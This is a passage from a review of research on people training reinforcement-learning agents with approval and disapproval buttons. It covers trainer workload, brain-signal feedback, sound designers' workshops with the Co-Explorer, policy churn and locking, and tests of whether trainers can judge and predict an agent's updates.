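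Peng and colleagues attribute stress to agents that jitter or behave unexpectedly, which forces the person to react at once. They also found that agents with random behaviour caused excessive fatigue because they were hard to monitor and correct, so each PVP agent always chooses the action it rates best. HACO's agents kept some randomness, which may explain part of their poor score. The researchers wrote the questionnaire and were testing their own method, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the large differences between agents.

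Many agents explore through random actions, which helps them learn but makes training less comfortable for the trainer. TAMER has an advantage because it explores in response to criticism, so the trainer can see what caused a change in its behaviour.

People may also find teaching easier when they know how well it is going. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people adjusted a reward function by hand to train a landing agent. One group received a score for how well the function matched their own preferences. This group reported less effort, less frustration and significantly lower overall workload (p = 0.02) than the group without the score. Their agents reached the landing pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. People who give binary feedback usually get no such score and have to judge progress by watching the agent.

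### Reading feedback from the brain

Some researchers want to remove the button and detect approval from the trainer's brain activity. One approach uses electrodes on the scalp to detect *error-related potentials*, brief electrical signals that occur when a person notices a mistake. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, cite earlier studies in which these signals made training more efficient. Their own study used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light into the front of the head to track changes in blood flow.

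In one study, researchers recorded the brain activity of 25 people as they watched or controlled an agent in three simulated tasks: moving a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft and playing the game Flappy Bird. While people watched, the agent sometimes switched from good behaviour to bad. The researchers then tested whether programs could identify from the recordings which kind of behaviour the person was seeing.

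The researchers scored the programs with F1, which combines the share of bad moments a program finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Guessing would score 0.50. Programs trained on data from several people averaged 0.67 on new recordings from the same people, and programs trained for one person reached 0.79. The programs did little better than guessing on someone new. After a short calibration with the new person's data, scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57.

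If two-thirds of the readings were correct and their errors were independent, an agent would need about 20 readings of the same move to judge it correctly 95 per cent of the time. The signal also arrives 5 to 7 seconds late, after Deep TAMER's window for a button press has closed. The recordings show that brain activity contains some information about an agent's performance, but Santaniello and colleagues didn't train an agent with these signals, so they didn't show that brain activity could replace a button.

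One argument for the method is that explicit feedback can increase mental workload. The NASA-TLX results don't test this, because the study compared watching the agent with controlling it, and nobody pressed "good" or "bad". Controlling was more demanding on nearly every scale. Watching the spacecraft and Flappy Bird produced the lowest workload, but participants called it "boring".

Boredom is a problem for this approach because the sensor depends on the person paying attention, and, unlike a trainer who presses a button, that person has nothing to do but watch. The researchers suspect that low engagement weakened the brain signals in some of the watching tasks. These tasks lasted only 2 to 5 minutes and always came before the controlling tasks, so the low workload scores don't show what an hour of watching would be like.

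### The button, the watching or the agent

A single judgment seems to take little effort. People reported low workload after rating a hundred clips, and a few extra thumbs-up or thumbs-down signals made no detectable difference to Coroiu and colleagues' participants. But training with binary feedback may require many more judgments than training with a richer signal. In Schiavi and colleagues' simulations, an agent needed about five times as many binary labels as directional hints to learn billiards. Even if each hint took twice as much effort as a binary label, the labels would take about 2.5 times as much effort in total.

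The trainer also has to watch the agent between presses. Participants in Santaniello and colleagues' study found a few minutes of watching easy but dull. Peng and colleagues' trainers had to be ready to take control of a moving car, and they found unpredictable agents tiring to monitor. Neither study measured the effect of watching for an hour while deciding whether to approve of each action.

The strongest evidence is about how the agent responds. Srivastava and colleagues' trainers used the same arrow keys throughout, and Peng and colleagues' trainers could always take over, but their frustration or stress varied greatly with the agent's behavior. This evidence is only indirect for binary feedback. Someone who tells an agent to go right can see immediately whether it obeys, but someone who presses "bad" may not find out whether the agent has learned until a similar situation comes up again.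 That delay could make an unresponsive agent less annoying, because each failure is harder to notice, or more annoying, because the trainer can't tell whether the presses have any effect.

The three possible sources of burden are connected. A binary signal gives the agent little information, so the agent may improve slowly, and the trainer has to watch for longer and press more often. Binary feedback could therefore be the easiest signal to give once but still the most frustrating way to train an agent. Krening's results fit this possibility, although free speech and software errors make them harder to interpret.

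No published study seems to have used NASA-TLX to compare binary with richer feedback while non-experts trained the same deep agent. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) is a useful model for part of such a study. It compares three ways for people with paralysis to tell an assistive robot what they prefer: a rating questionnaire, choices between pairs and free comments. Each participant uses all three in a varied order, and the researchers measure time and workload. However, none of the methods is simple approval or disapproval, and participants watch recordings of a robot that doesn't learn from them.

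Researchers could compare the workload of different kinds of feedback by having each person train the same agent on the same task with each of three methods: two buttons, a rating scale and directional hints. They would need to measure workload both after a fixed time and after the agent reached a fixed level of performance, because a signal that is pleasant to give for 10 minutes may take an hour to produce a useful policy. Adding a group that only watched the agent would show how much of the workload comes from monitoring. Varying how quickly the agent responds to each type of signal would help to separate dislike of the buttons from dislike of a slow learner.

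The study would also have to be larger than most existing ones. When each person tries two methods, researchers need about 34 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Islam and colleagues had 11 participants, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* had eight.

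## Workshops and first-person reports: sound designers training an agent by approval

In *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration*, Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues (2021) asked trainers what they meant when they pressed a button, which questionnaires about frustration don't reveal. The researchers worked with 14 French professionals, including sound designers, composers, musicians and teachers, and built an agent that changes a software synthesiser's settings in response to positive and negative feedback.

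A synthesiser of this kind generates sound from numbers that control qualities such as pitch or noise, and it often has dozens of knobs. A designer may start turning them with only a vague idea of the sound they want. The researchers therefore wanted an agent that would help people find interesting sounds during a session, rather than a trained agent for later use.

### Exploring by hand

Four of the professionals took part in a pilot study, each for about two hours. They first searched for a sound they liked using three panels, with 2, 6 and 12 unlabelled knobs. One always worked analytically, turning each knob through its full range to learn what it did, while another always moved knobs at random, hoping to find a good sound by chance. The other two mixed these approaches. All four felt limited by the knobs, especially when there were many. One got "fed up" with the 12-knob panel and stopped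 using some of its knobs.

### Two buttons and three agents

The researchers then hid the 12 knobs and gave each person two buttons, + and −. After each press, an agent moved one knob up or down, which changed the sound. People were supposed to press + when a move brought the sound closer to something they enjoyed, and − when it took it further away. This first agent used Sarsa with a table instead of a deep network, and each knob had only three positions.

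Each person tried three versions of the agent. One always made the move with the highest learned value, one moved at random, and one did each half the time. Nobody strongly preferred any version, and only one person noticed that the random agent was random. Scurto and colleagues suggest that Sarsa didn't suit the task, or that the interface was too restrictive.

The size of the table is a simpler explanation. Twelve knobs with three positions each allow 3¹² = 531,441 settings. People spent about six minutes with each agent, and three of the four pressed a button every 2.6 seconds on average, which gives about 140 moves. So in nearly every setting it reached, the "learning" agent had no earlier feedback to use.

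All four people enjoyed following the agent's moves and said they forgot about the knobs and concentrated on the sound. But they soon became frustrated because the agent didn't always react properly to their feedback. One complained that after repeated criticism "it keeps straight into it!" An agent with a table can do this even if it learns from every press. If it turns a knob up and the person presses −, it learns to avoid that move from the old setting, but it is now in a new setting, where it may turn the same knob up again.

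### What the redesign added

The participants asked for richer feedback, more control over the agent's path, a better algorithm and access to the knobs. The researchers responded with the Co-Explorer, which has several controls besides the original two buttons:

| Control | What it does | Why the researchers included it |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding feedback, + or − | Judges the direction of the agent's recent moves | Kept from the first version |
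| Zone feedback, + or − | Marks the current group of similar sounds as interesting or uninteresting | People wanted to express more |
| History | Returns to an earlier sound | People couldn't undo a move |
| Change zone | Jumps to an unexplored group of settings | People wanted to direct the search |
| Autonomous mode | Lets the agent make ten moves a second without waiting for a press | One person suggested continuous exploration |
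| Knobs | Let the person change the sound directly | People wanted to combine the agent with their usual tools |
| Reset | Erases all the feedback | People could start afresh |

The agent learns what the person likes only from the two kinds of feedback. These separate judgments that had shared a single pair of buttons, because two people in the pilot distinguished between disliking a change and disliking the sound itself. *FRESH* similarly distinguishes between actions and states.

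The Co-Explorer uses Deep TAMER, so it applies feedback on one setting to similar ones. This allowed the researchers to give each knob 100 positions instead of three, although they reduced the number of knobs to ten. They kept Deep TAMER's focus on immediate approval because people may change their goals as they explore, which makes a long-term total of their feedback a poor target.

They also gave the agent an incentive to visit unfamiliar settings, in the form of an extra reward:

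bonus = √(1 ÷ (V + 0.01))

Here V is an estimate of how often the agent has visited a setting, including visits to similar settings. When V is 1, the bonus is about 1, the same size as one press of approval, and when V is 100 it is 0.1. The agent also made some moves specifically to reach less-visited settings, so some of its unpredictability was deliberate. These moves started at 10 per cent of all its moves and fell towards zero during the session.

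### A workshop with 12 professionals

Twelve professionals, two of whom had been in the pilot, tested the Co-Explorer in a three-hour workshop. The researchers first explained how it worked. In the first task, participants explored a set of sounds for 25 minutes and then picked five that represented its variety. In the second, they had 30 minutes to create two sounds for each of four pictures. Each task used different synthesiser settings and began with an untrained agent.

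People used the controls very differently in the first task:

| Control | Use during the first task |
|---|---|
| Autonomous mode | 13 minutes on average; ten people used it in short bursts, and two in single runs of 9 and 21 minutes |
| Guiding feedback | 54 to 1,489 presses per person, 55% positive on average |
| Zone feedback | 10 to 233 presses per person, 72% positive on average |
| Change zone | 14 to 90 times per person |

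The most active person gave guiding feedback about once a second, and the least active about once every 28 seconds. An agent tuned for one of them could easily be too sensitive or too slow for the other.

In the second task, some people took the lead, jumping between groups of sounds, marking the ones they liked and then making variations by hand or with short runs of the agent. Others let the agent run for long periods and steered it with guiding feedback. One participant who was used to working quickly couldn't "spend so much time listening to the agent wandering around". Another was happy to be "pushed around" by it more than in their usual practice.

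Everyone found the agent easier to work with in the second task. One person thought it suited creative and subjective work better, and another said the settings made more sense with a creative goal. Both comments support the idea that people find it easier to judge a sound when they have a use for it. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice probably helped too.

### What the presses meant

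One person in the pilot pressed a button every 0.9 seconds, and only 17 per cent of the presses were positive. It would be risky to conclude from the log alone that this person was very dissatisfied, because the interviews show that participants did not always use the buttons to judge a sound. One of the four participants used − to mean "change sound", and one sometimes pressed the other button to see what would happen. In the workshop, too, a participant used feedback to send the agent in another direction "without any value judgement".

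Deep TAMER cannot recognise these intentions. If someone likes a sound but presses − because they have heard enough of it, the agent learns to predict disapproval for the moves that led to it. It may then avoid similar sounds that the person would have enjoyed.

Silence was also ambiguous. One participant felt that when the agent was going in the right direction, they should take time to see where it went. Their silence could mean approval, but Deep TAMER doesn't learn approval from silence. Another participant hesitated to mark zones as negative for fear of losing access to part of the sound space, so the high share of positive zone feedback may partly reflect caution about the − button.

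A score for the agent's final behaviour would not have revealed any of this. The interviews show ways people depart from an algorithm's assumptions, which is useful even if only one person mentions each, but they can't show how common each departure is. The participants were also professionals who had agreed to try an experimental tool, and some shared their views in a group discussion, where they could influence one another.

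### Whether the agent seemed to learn

One workshop participant described "beautiful moments" in which they could anticipate what the agent was doing, while another wanted to feel its contribution but said "I couldn't". Three people wished it reacted to feedback more quickly, and five wanted to slow its movements so they could guide it more precisely. When someone could hear exactly what was wrong with a sound, turning a knob was quicker than waiting for the agent to learn.

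All 12 participants nevertheless wanted to spend more time teaching the agent. The work evidently didn't put them off, but a single workshop can't show whether they would still want to do it after a month of daily use.

Being able to anticipate the agent doesn't prove that it had learned, because it changed one knob by a hundredth of its range at a time, and its path could feel predictable even if feedback had little effect. The workshop had no comparison agent that ignored its trainer. Scurto and colleagues report that people in a separate study could distinguish a learning agent from a random one, but suspect that people notice an agent's overall effect on the exploration more than differences between particular methods of exploring. They also knew of no way to measure how well an agent learns from someone whose goals are still forming.

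In another experiment, fourteen people alternated between the Co-Explorer and ordinary knobs, giving the agent only guiding feedback, and rated each on 5-point scales between opposite adjectives. They rated the Co-Explorer significantly higher on qualities such as inventive and exciting (p < 0.05), and the knobs significantly higher on qualities such as clear and efficient (p < 0.001). Ratings of how enjoyable the two were did not differ significantly.

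The ratings indicate that people found the agent more stimulating to use than knobs. Scurto and colleagues say the results prove that the agent supports creativity better, but nobody judged whether the resulting sounds were more original or better. The participants were already familiar with knobs, which probably helps explain why they found the knobs clearer.

In *Towards Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Visi and Tanaka (2020) used the same software to connect gestures to sounds. In their first prototype, the user chooses four sounds and the agent proposes a phone position for each. A neural network fills in the sounds between these positions, so the user can play the result by tilting the phone. The user then approves or disapproves of the proposal, or presses a third button to ask for something very different.

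Eight people tried it at a workshop in London and answered a questionnaire. They gave high ratings for discovery, surprise and fun, but relatively low ones when asked whether their feedback had led to interactions they liked better. Visi and Tanaka point out that the agent needs several rounds of feedback, which is difficult in a short demonstration. The ratings suggest that people can enjoy an agent's proposals without feeling that their feedback has improved them.

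The participants also disagreed about binary feedback. Several wanted to tell the agent what they liked about a proposal, while others appreciated that two buttons let them move quickly through proposals. Visi later used the system to develop a stage piece, and the two researchers felt that more ways to give feedback might have distracted from listening.

### When surprise is useful

The sound designers wanted surprises. One of them defined exploring as a state of mind where "you do not aim at something precise". Another said the agent "forced me to try and hear sounds that I liked less", and that this opened up possibilities they rarely considered in their own work. Scurto and colleagues conclude that designers of creative tools should sometimes exploit an agent's imperfect behaviour to take people out of their comfort zones.

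This conclusion depends on whether the agent's mistakes can be discarded. If each sound independently has a 2 per cent chance of being worth keeping, someone who listens to 100 sounds has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one, and can discard the rest. A self-driving car with an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious error at each of 100 junctions has the same 87 per cent chance of making at least one, but that error can't be discarded, so a passenger needs the car to perform well enough at every junction. A sound designer can benefit from a varied set of results even if most are bad. This may be why sound designers could enjoy unexpected behaviour, while Peng and colleagues' trainers found it stressful in a driving task.

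Even in creative work, people objected when the agent seemed to ignore them. The pilot participants enjoyed its wandering until it kept going in a direction they had rejected. In the workshop, people could stop the agent, go back or take over the knobs, and one woman found this especially helpful when she couldn't guide it. People seem to welcome surprises most when they can easily undo them, but the evidence can't establish this because the researchers changed the algorithm and the controls at the same time. For the same reason, the workshop's mostly positive reception can't be credited to the two buttons alone.

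People may also be more tolerant because they think they are working with a machine. In *How do Musicians Experience Jamming with a Co-Creative "AI"?* (Thelle and Fiebrink, 2022), musicians played with an "AI agent" that was secretly a human keyboard player. They said they expected less musicality from it than from a person and felt less bound by musical rules. Similar expectations could explain some of the sound designers' patience with the Co-Explorer.

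### Training as a performance

Scurto also performed with the agent. Scurto and Chemla--Romeu-Santos (2021), in *Machine Learning for Computer Music Multidisciplinary Research*, describe *ægo*, an improvised piece for one performer, which they created by combining the agent with a neural network that generates sound. The performer gives positive or negative feedback by turning their hands front or back. According to Chemla--Romeu-Santos, in *Portfolio*, the performer gradually stops giving consistent feedback, which leaves the outcome of the agent's learning open. The performer no longer has to teach the agent their preferences, so they listen closely and learn to improvise.

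*Musicking Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Scurto, 2022), a reflection on this work, describes how a musician first composes the space of possible sounds, then improvises by guiding the agent through it. Scurto designed the agent and composed for it, so the account is limited evidence of how other musicians would experience it. Most experiments would count this use of feedback as failed training, because *ægo* treats as part of the piece the inconsistent signals that are a problem for someone who wants a reliable policy.

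A group of artists in Montreal had a similar experience without planning it. Perreault, Drouin-Trempe and colleagues (2025), in *From Performance to Installation*, adapted the Co-Explorer to control images as well as sound, and had to train it for several hours to get interesting results. At first they praised it for reaching unusual places, but later they grew tired of the same patterns and criticised what they had praised.

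Deep TAMER has difficulty with such a change of taste because it keeps learning from stored feedback. If its memory contains ten early approvals and ten later criticisms of the same move, the best single prediction is 0, even though the artist now dislikes the move. COACH would adapt faster, but it would treat the criticism as evidence that the move was worse than the agent's usual behaviour, when the artist was only bored with it.

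The artists gradually stopped giving feedback, which they attribute to the agent's behaviour becoming stable. They started out making a live performance and ended up with an installation that ran by itself.

Perreault and colleagues then let the public train an agent in *Trëma*, an installation at two outdoor festivals in Quebec. It was much larger than the one proposed earlier in *Riding the Co-Explorers* (Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and Bevilacqua, 2018), in which visitors to a conference would train one agent together over several days. *Trëma* had two projection screens, each 3.5 metres across, along with lasers, fog and loudspeakers. Visitors could press a green button for approval, a red one for disapproval, or a star to send the agent somewhere completely different.

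More than 5,000 people a night walked around and through the installation. Many of them, especially children, pressed the buttons frantically to see what would happen and didn't realise they were training anything. The artists decided a gallery would suit the work better. For a later version, they invited other artists to perform with it and replaced the three-button pedestal with a tablet. The tablet kept the buttons and added a slider for each setting and switches that let a person take control from the agent.

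## Tests of whether trainers can foresee and judge the agent's behaviour

Sound designers could enjoy an agent that surprised them because they could discard any sound they disliked. But someone training a robot to cross a room needs to know what it will do when a chair is in the way, and whether the latest training made it better or worse. The trainer must judge this mostly from the behaviour they happened to watch.

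### Random action, change over time and odd generalisation

Suppose the robot has learned to go east from a certain square but then goes north. It may have picked a random move to explore, or its policy may have changed since the trainer last saw it on that square. Or the policy may be the same, but the network is responding in a way no person would expect to a change in the camera image, perhaps because someone moved a lamp.

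A designer can tell random action, a changed policy and odd generalisation apart by freezing the network's weights. If the robot then makes different moves in an identical situation, it is acting at random. If it always goes north but a copy saved yesterday goes east, the policy has changed. If both copies go east with the lamp in its old place and north with the lamp in its new one, the cause is odd generalisation. A trainer who has only two feedback buttons can't run these checks, and to them all three look like disobedience.

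| Cause | What a designer can do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random action | Make the agent always take the action it rates best | It may never try a better one |
| Change over time | Update the visible policy less often, or let the trainer restore an earlier one | Feedback takes longer to show an effect |
| Odd generalisation | Show the trainer what the agent does in unfamiliar situations | The trainer has more to watch |

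Random action is the easiest of the three causes to remove, as was done in Peng and colleagues' driving agents and in Deep COACH's Minecraft agents. The other two are harder to deal with because they come from the way a deep network learns.

### Why the policy keeps changing

A trainer's press changes weights that the network uses for many different images, so correcting the robot on one square can change its preferred move on another. An agent with a replay buffer also keeps learning between presses, and each of these updates can have side effects too. If the trainer's reaction time caused the agent to attach some stored signals to the wrong moves, the agent learns from those mistakes repeatedly.

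In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) took agents that were learning Atari games from the score and compared their preferred actions in a sample of stored situations before and after a single update. In a typical run, the preferred action changed in about 10 per cent of the situations. The rate was still about 5 per cent late in training, when the agents had stopped improving, so much of the change served no purpose. If each of a robot's preferred moves had an independent 10 per cent chance of changing, a single update would have a 41 per cent chance of altering at least one move on a five-move route.

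The researchers also asked more than 50 specialists in deep reinforcement learning how many updates it would take to change the agent's preferred action in 10 per cent of situations. The specialists included three inventors of the deep Q-network, the type of agent in question. The median answer was 1,000, but the correct answer was about one. A trainer with no technical background is unlikely to guess better.

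These agents learned without human feedback, and their networks had at least 1.7 million trainable weights. Deep TAMER and Deep COACH freeze their encoders and train only a small network on top, which probably makes them more stable. Schaul and colleagues found that the rate of change rose with the number of layers being trained and dropped sharply when they trained only a linear model. A follow-up, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), analyses how unexpected changes in a network's value estimates and in its policy affect each other.

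An agent's preferred action changes more easily when another action scores almost as high. Schaul and colleagues saw fewer such changes with a learning method that widened the gap between the best action and the rest. Deep COACH's entropy bonus narrows the gap to keep the agent responsive to criticism, but this may also let an unrelated update change its behaviour. Designers may therefore have to give up some responsiveness to get a stable policy.

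Removing random actions doesn't make a learning agent consistent either. When Schaul and colleagues removed them, their agents still explored enough to learn well in many games, because their preferences kept changing. A designer could hide these changes by controlling the agent with a copy of the policy that is refreshed only occasionally. In the Atari experiments, refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the exploration benefit. But Deep TAMER made only about 2,800 updates in a 15-minute session, so at that rate its trainer would have seen the behaviour change twice.

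### Forgetting and looping in Minecraft

In Minecraft, Arumugam and colleagues taught a Deep COACH agent to walk around the edge of a room. Towards the end of training, the agent sometimes cut into or across the middle, which they attribute to a few updates from the replay buffer. It almost always recovered after a few more updates. The agent's behaviour can therefore get worse when the trainer has done nothing, and a trainer who doesn't know this might blame their most recent feedback.

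Deep TAMER did worse, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. It also got stuck alternating between left and right turns. This happened because each signal applied to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 2 seconds earlier, so successive signals covered overlapping behaviour. If the agent turns left and then right within that window, and the trainer praises only the left turn, the network learns to predict praise for both. The agent may then favour turning right when it sees the view that follows a left turn, and turning left when it sees the view that follows a right turn.

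### Locking

The original COACH, which used a linear model instead of a deep network, occasionally repeated a single action, and no amount of feedback could make it stop. The COACH update helps explain why. It adjusts the preference scores in proportion to how improbable the chosen action was, so it barely changes a policy that is nearly certain.

Suppose the robot can go east or north, and the probability that it chooses east is 0.98. It goes east and the trainer presses "bad". With a step size of 1, the update subtracts 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 from east's score and adds 0.02 to north's. The probability of east falls only to about 0.979. If the probability had started at 0.5, the same press would have cut it to 0.27.

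| Consecutive "bad" presses | Probability of east |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.79 |
| 28 | 0.38 |

Removing random action makes the robot easier to predict but harder to correct. If it always takes its most probable action, it goes east every time for the first 27 presses. The trainer sees no sign that the criticism is working and may well give up just before it does. Praise for north would work much faster, since a single press would lower the probability of east to 0.87, about as far as 23 criticisms would. But the robot never goes north, so the trainer cannot praise it for doing so.

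The example shows why a locked policy is slow to change, but not how it became locked. Arumugam and colleagues suspect the linear model was the cause, because it mapped a large input directly to a few actions. They ran five trials of one task and three of the other, so it is hard to say how common these failures are. Both trainers co-wrote the paper, and their knowledge of the algorithms didn't prevent the failures.

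### Judging whether an update helped

No published study seems to have had people train a deep agent with two buttons and then predict what it would do in new situations. In the closest test, *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked people whether their feedback had improved an agent. They analysed data from 280 people recruited online. The agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and trying to avoid lava on its way to a goal. Participants knew the scoring, which gave 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step.

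Each person went through five rounds. In each, they watched the agent play on one board, then reviewed its moves and named a better action wherever they disagreed. This feedback was corrective, not binary, and the agent didn't learn from it in the usual sense. The researchers had trained six policies in advance, each with different priorities, and the system switched to a related policy that agreed most often with the person's corrections so far.

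Participants then chose between the old policy and the new one. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse. What they saw before choosing depended on their group:

- **No demonstration:** a message said that the agent had been updated, and the system adopted the new policy automatically.
- **Same board:** both policies played the board on which the person had just given feedback.
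- **Random board:** both policies played a board that the system picked at random.
- **Largest difference:** both policies played the board on which their scores differed most.

The researchers counted a choice as correct overall if the chosen policy scored better on average across 18 boards. When the update had made the agent worse, people who saw the same board chose correctly only 42 per cent of the time, worse than chance. People who saw the board with the largest difference were right 73 per cent of the time (p = 0.0002).

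Replaying the same board is a good way to check whether the agent has picked up a particular correction, but it is a mistake to take the replay as evidence about other situations. When the update was an improvement, 90 per cent of choices in the group that saw this replay were correct for that board, compared with 78 per cent in the group that saw the largest difference. A trainer who watches a robot and presses buttons is in much the same position as someone watching the replay, because they see the agent mainly in situations where they have just taught it.

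Expecting an update to help was also reasonable, because 65 per cent of updates in the group with no demonstration improved the average score. A person who accepts every update will usually be right, but will also accept all the harmful ones.

Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups that saw a demonstration. Those who saw the same board agreed more strongly that it showed how their feedback had changed the agent (p = 0.042), even though this demonstration was less useful. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings could easily choose the replay that hides harmful updates.

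Showing the largest difference also led to better agents. Agents trained by that group ended with an average score of 9.77, compared with 9.02 for the group that saw random boards and 8.11 for the group with no demonstration, which couldn't reject an update. A random board is probably less helpful because two policies that differ only near lava can look identical when the lava isn't near the agent's path.

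At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a cash bonus. Those who chose the agent had significantly better agents than those who chose themselves, but only in the group that saw the largest differences. In that group, trust was therefore somewhat related to how good the agent was.

The method has a serious limitation for agents trained by approval. The system needed the scoring formula to find the board with the largest difference, and people who train by approval often have no such formula. A designer could instead look for situations in which the old and new policies choose different actions, which requires no score. Solomon and colleagues mention earlier work on highlighting such disagreements but didn't test it.

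Their task may also have been easier than judging a deep agent after live training. Each of the six policies had been fully trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so a bad update usually gave the agent the wrong priorities. A network trained on a few hundred feedback presses may fail in less orderly ways. It also changes continually, while their agent changed in five steps with a comparison after each.

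### Showing the trainer uncertainty or performance

An agent can also give its trainer information during training. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) tested two displays with 51 people who trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris over the internet. As in the earlier Tetris experiments, the agent had no deep network, and trainers could strengthen a signal by pressing a key repeatedly. They could come back as often as they liked for a week.

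One group saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move, another saw a chart of the lines it had cleared in each game, and a control group saw neither.

| Display | People | Key presses | Training time | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 645 |
| Performance | 16 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1,242 |

The key presses and training times are multiples of the control group's. Trainers who saw either display gave significantly more feedback, but only agents in the performance group did better than the control group on average. Li and colleagues conclude that showing performance improves the agent and showing uncertainty makes it worse. But neither difference in final performance was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24), so the experiment is only weak evidence that the displays change what the agent learns, though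 it is good evidence that they change how much people teach.

The way the researchers calculated uncertainty suggests why extra feedback might not have helped. The agent found the three most similar situations in which it had received feedback, and measured how far each was from the current one:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar situation, and d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the next two. If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, U is 3.2. When the trainer presses a key, the current situation joins the list at a distance of 0. The distances become 0, 2 and 4, and U drops to 1.2 whether the trainer pressed the right key or the wrong one.

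The chart shows where the agent has had feedback but not whether that feedback was good, so a trainer can shrink the bars by pressing either key. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that a trainer distracted by trying to shrink the bars could give poor feedback and leave the agent no better. They compare this to the management saying "you get what you measure". Li, Hung and colleagues had earlier reported, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, that trainers in the same experiment who saw the performance chart concentrated their feedback on a narrower range of similar situations than the other trainers did.

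The performance chart and Solomon and colleagues' most useful demonstration both require a score that a program can compute. An uncertainty display doesn't, and it may still help people decide when to stop training. In *AI2T* (2024), people taught a future tutoring agent, grading the steps it proposed for each problem. One participant said they "definitely would have stopped teaching it earlier" if they hadn't seen its low confidence on problems it seemed to have mastered. This is one person's account of learning from the display that they had misjudged the agent.

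### Gaze and visible predictions

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) made Sophie, the simulated cake-baking robot, show uncertainty by looking at objects before acting. Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each action whose estimated value was close to the best. It looked at only one object when it had a clear favourite, and at several in turn when it had not settled on an action.

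Players could give rewards and also click on an object to recommend it. Thomaz compared players who saw the robot's gaze with players who had the same controls but did not see it. For each recommendation, Thomaz recorded how many actions the robot could choose from when it arrived.

| When the recommendation arrived | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer actions to choose from | 85% | 79% |
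| Three or more actions to choose from | 36% | 48% |

The rows add up to more than 100 per cent because moments with exactly three options count in both. Players who saw the gaze gave a larger share of their recommendations when the robot had many options, and a smaller share when it had few. Both differences were statistically significant in one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction.

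Part of the shift may come from players having more time to respond, since the robot waits longer when it looks at four objects than when it looks at one. Without gaze, the wait was always the same, although Thomaz argues that those players still had ample opportunity to respond. Li and colleagues note that the gaze reduced unnecessary guidance without making the robot learn better. The experiment measured recommendations about what to do next, so it doesn't show that gaze would improve the timing of approval and disapproval. Sophie used a table of values, which makes uncertainty easy to read. A deep network can assign one action a much higher value than the others in a situation unlike any it has trained on, and gaze based on those values would then signal confidence when the trainer most needs a warning.

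*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested a learner that showed its predictions while people taught it, by demonstration, to sort objects into bins. When someone picked up an object, the learner first moved towards the bin it predicted was correct. In studies with 87 people online and with a physical robot that signalled with its gaze, this feedback could improve both the teaching and the teachers' estimates of what the learner had learned.

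In their simulations, teachers who lacked this information and had mistaken assumptions about the learner greatly overestimated how well it was doing. If the learner couldn't represent a relevant feature, such as an object's shape, showing the teacher its predictions couldn't help it learn the task, but did let the teacher discover that something was wrong. Likewise, if a deep agent's frozen encoder misses the ball in a bowling game, its trainer would save time by discovering this early.

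People can also misread a robot's gaze. With the physical robot, the effects were stronger when participants knew what its gaze meant. Some who didn't know thought the robot was acknowledging them or just needed to look there to see.

### Trainers' mental models

People form ideas about how an agent learns even when nobody explains it to them. Many of Sophie's players described the robot as a "stage" learner that improved in sudden jumps, which was a reasonable account of how its learning looked from outside. It is harder to form an accurate idea of how a deep agent learns when stored feedback from ten minutes ago also changes its behaviour.

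The kind of feedback people give may also affect how well they think the agent follows it. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), some of the 20 participants judged an agent's actions as good or bad, and the others told it to go left or right. Those who gave directions rated the agent as better able to follow their advice, perhaps because they could see at once whether it obeyed. These ratings do not measure whether participants could predict the agent's behaviour.

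A person can predict an agent's next move by working out its goal and what they would do in its place, or by remembering what it did in a similar situation and expecting the same again. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied both strategies with 147 people. Each person saw a short summary containing examples of an agent's actions, then predicted its actions in situations that weren't in the summary. Some summaries were designed for people who infer goals and others for people who rely on similarity. The agents either moved around a grid or chose drugs for a simulated patient.

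People reasoned differently in the two tasks, and in some cases they predicted better when the summary matched how they reasoned. So a designer can't assume that one set of examples will work for every agent.

Inferring a goal may be the wrong way to predict an agent trained by approval. Someone who has watched a robot walk to a door a dozen times will naturally assume that it is trying to reach the door and will find another way if a table blocks the path. But a myopic agent doesn't plan a route, and none of Knox and Stone's myopic agents reached the water once the usual path was closed. People would probably predict such an agent better on familiar squares if they expected it to act as it had in similar situations, though they may still misjudge which images a deep network treats as similar.

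Summaries can correct some of these expectations. Lage and colleagues cite earlier studies in which summaries helped people assess agents' abilities and anticipate their actions. They also cite a finding that people can learn to anticipate an agent if they see enough examples, although some behaviour never becomes fully predictable. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered factual questions about a team of robots, such as which robot would most likely complete a task. They answered more questions correctly with a summary of how the robots worked together than with separate diagrams of each robot's behaviour.

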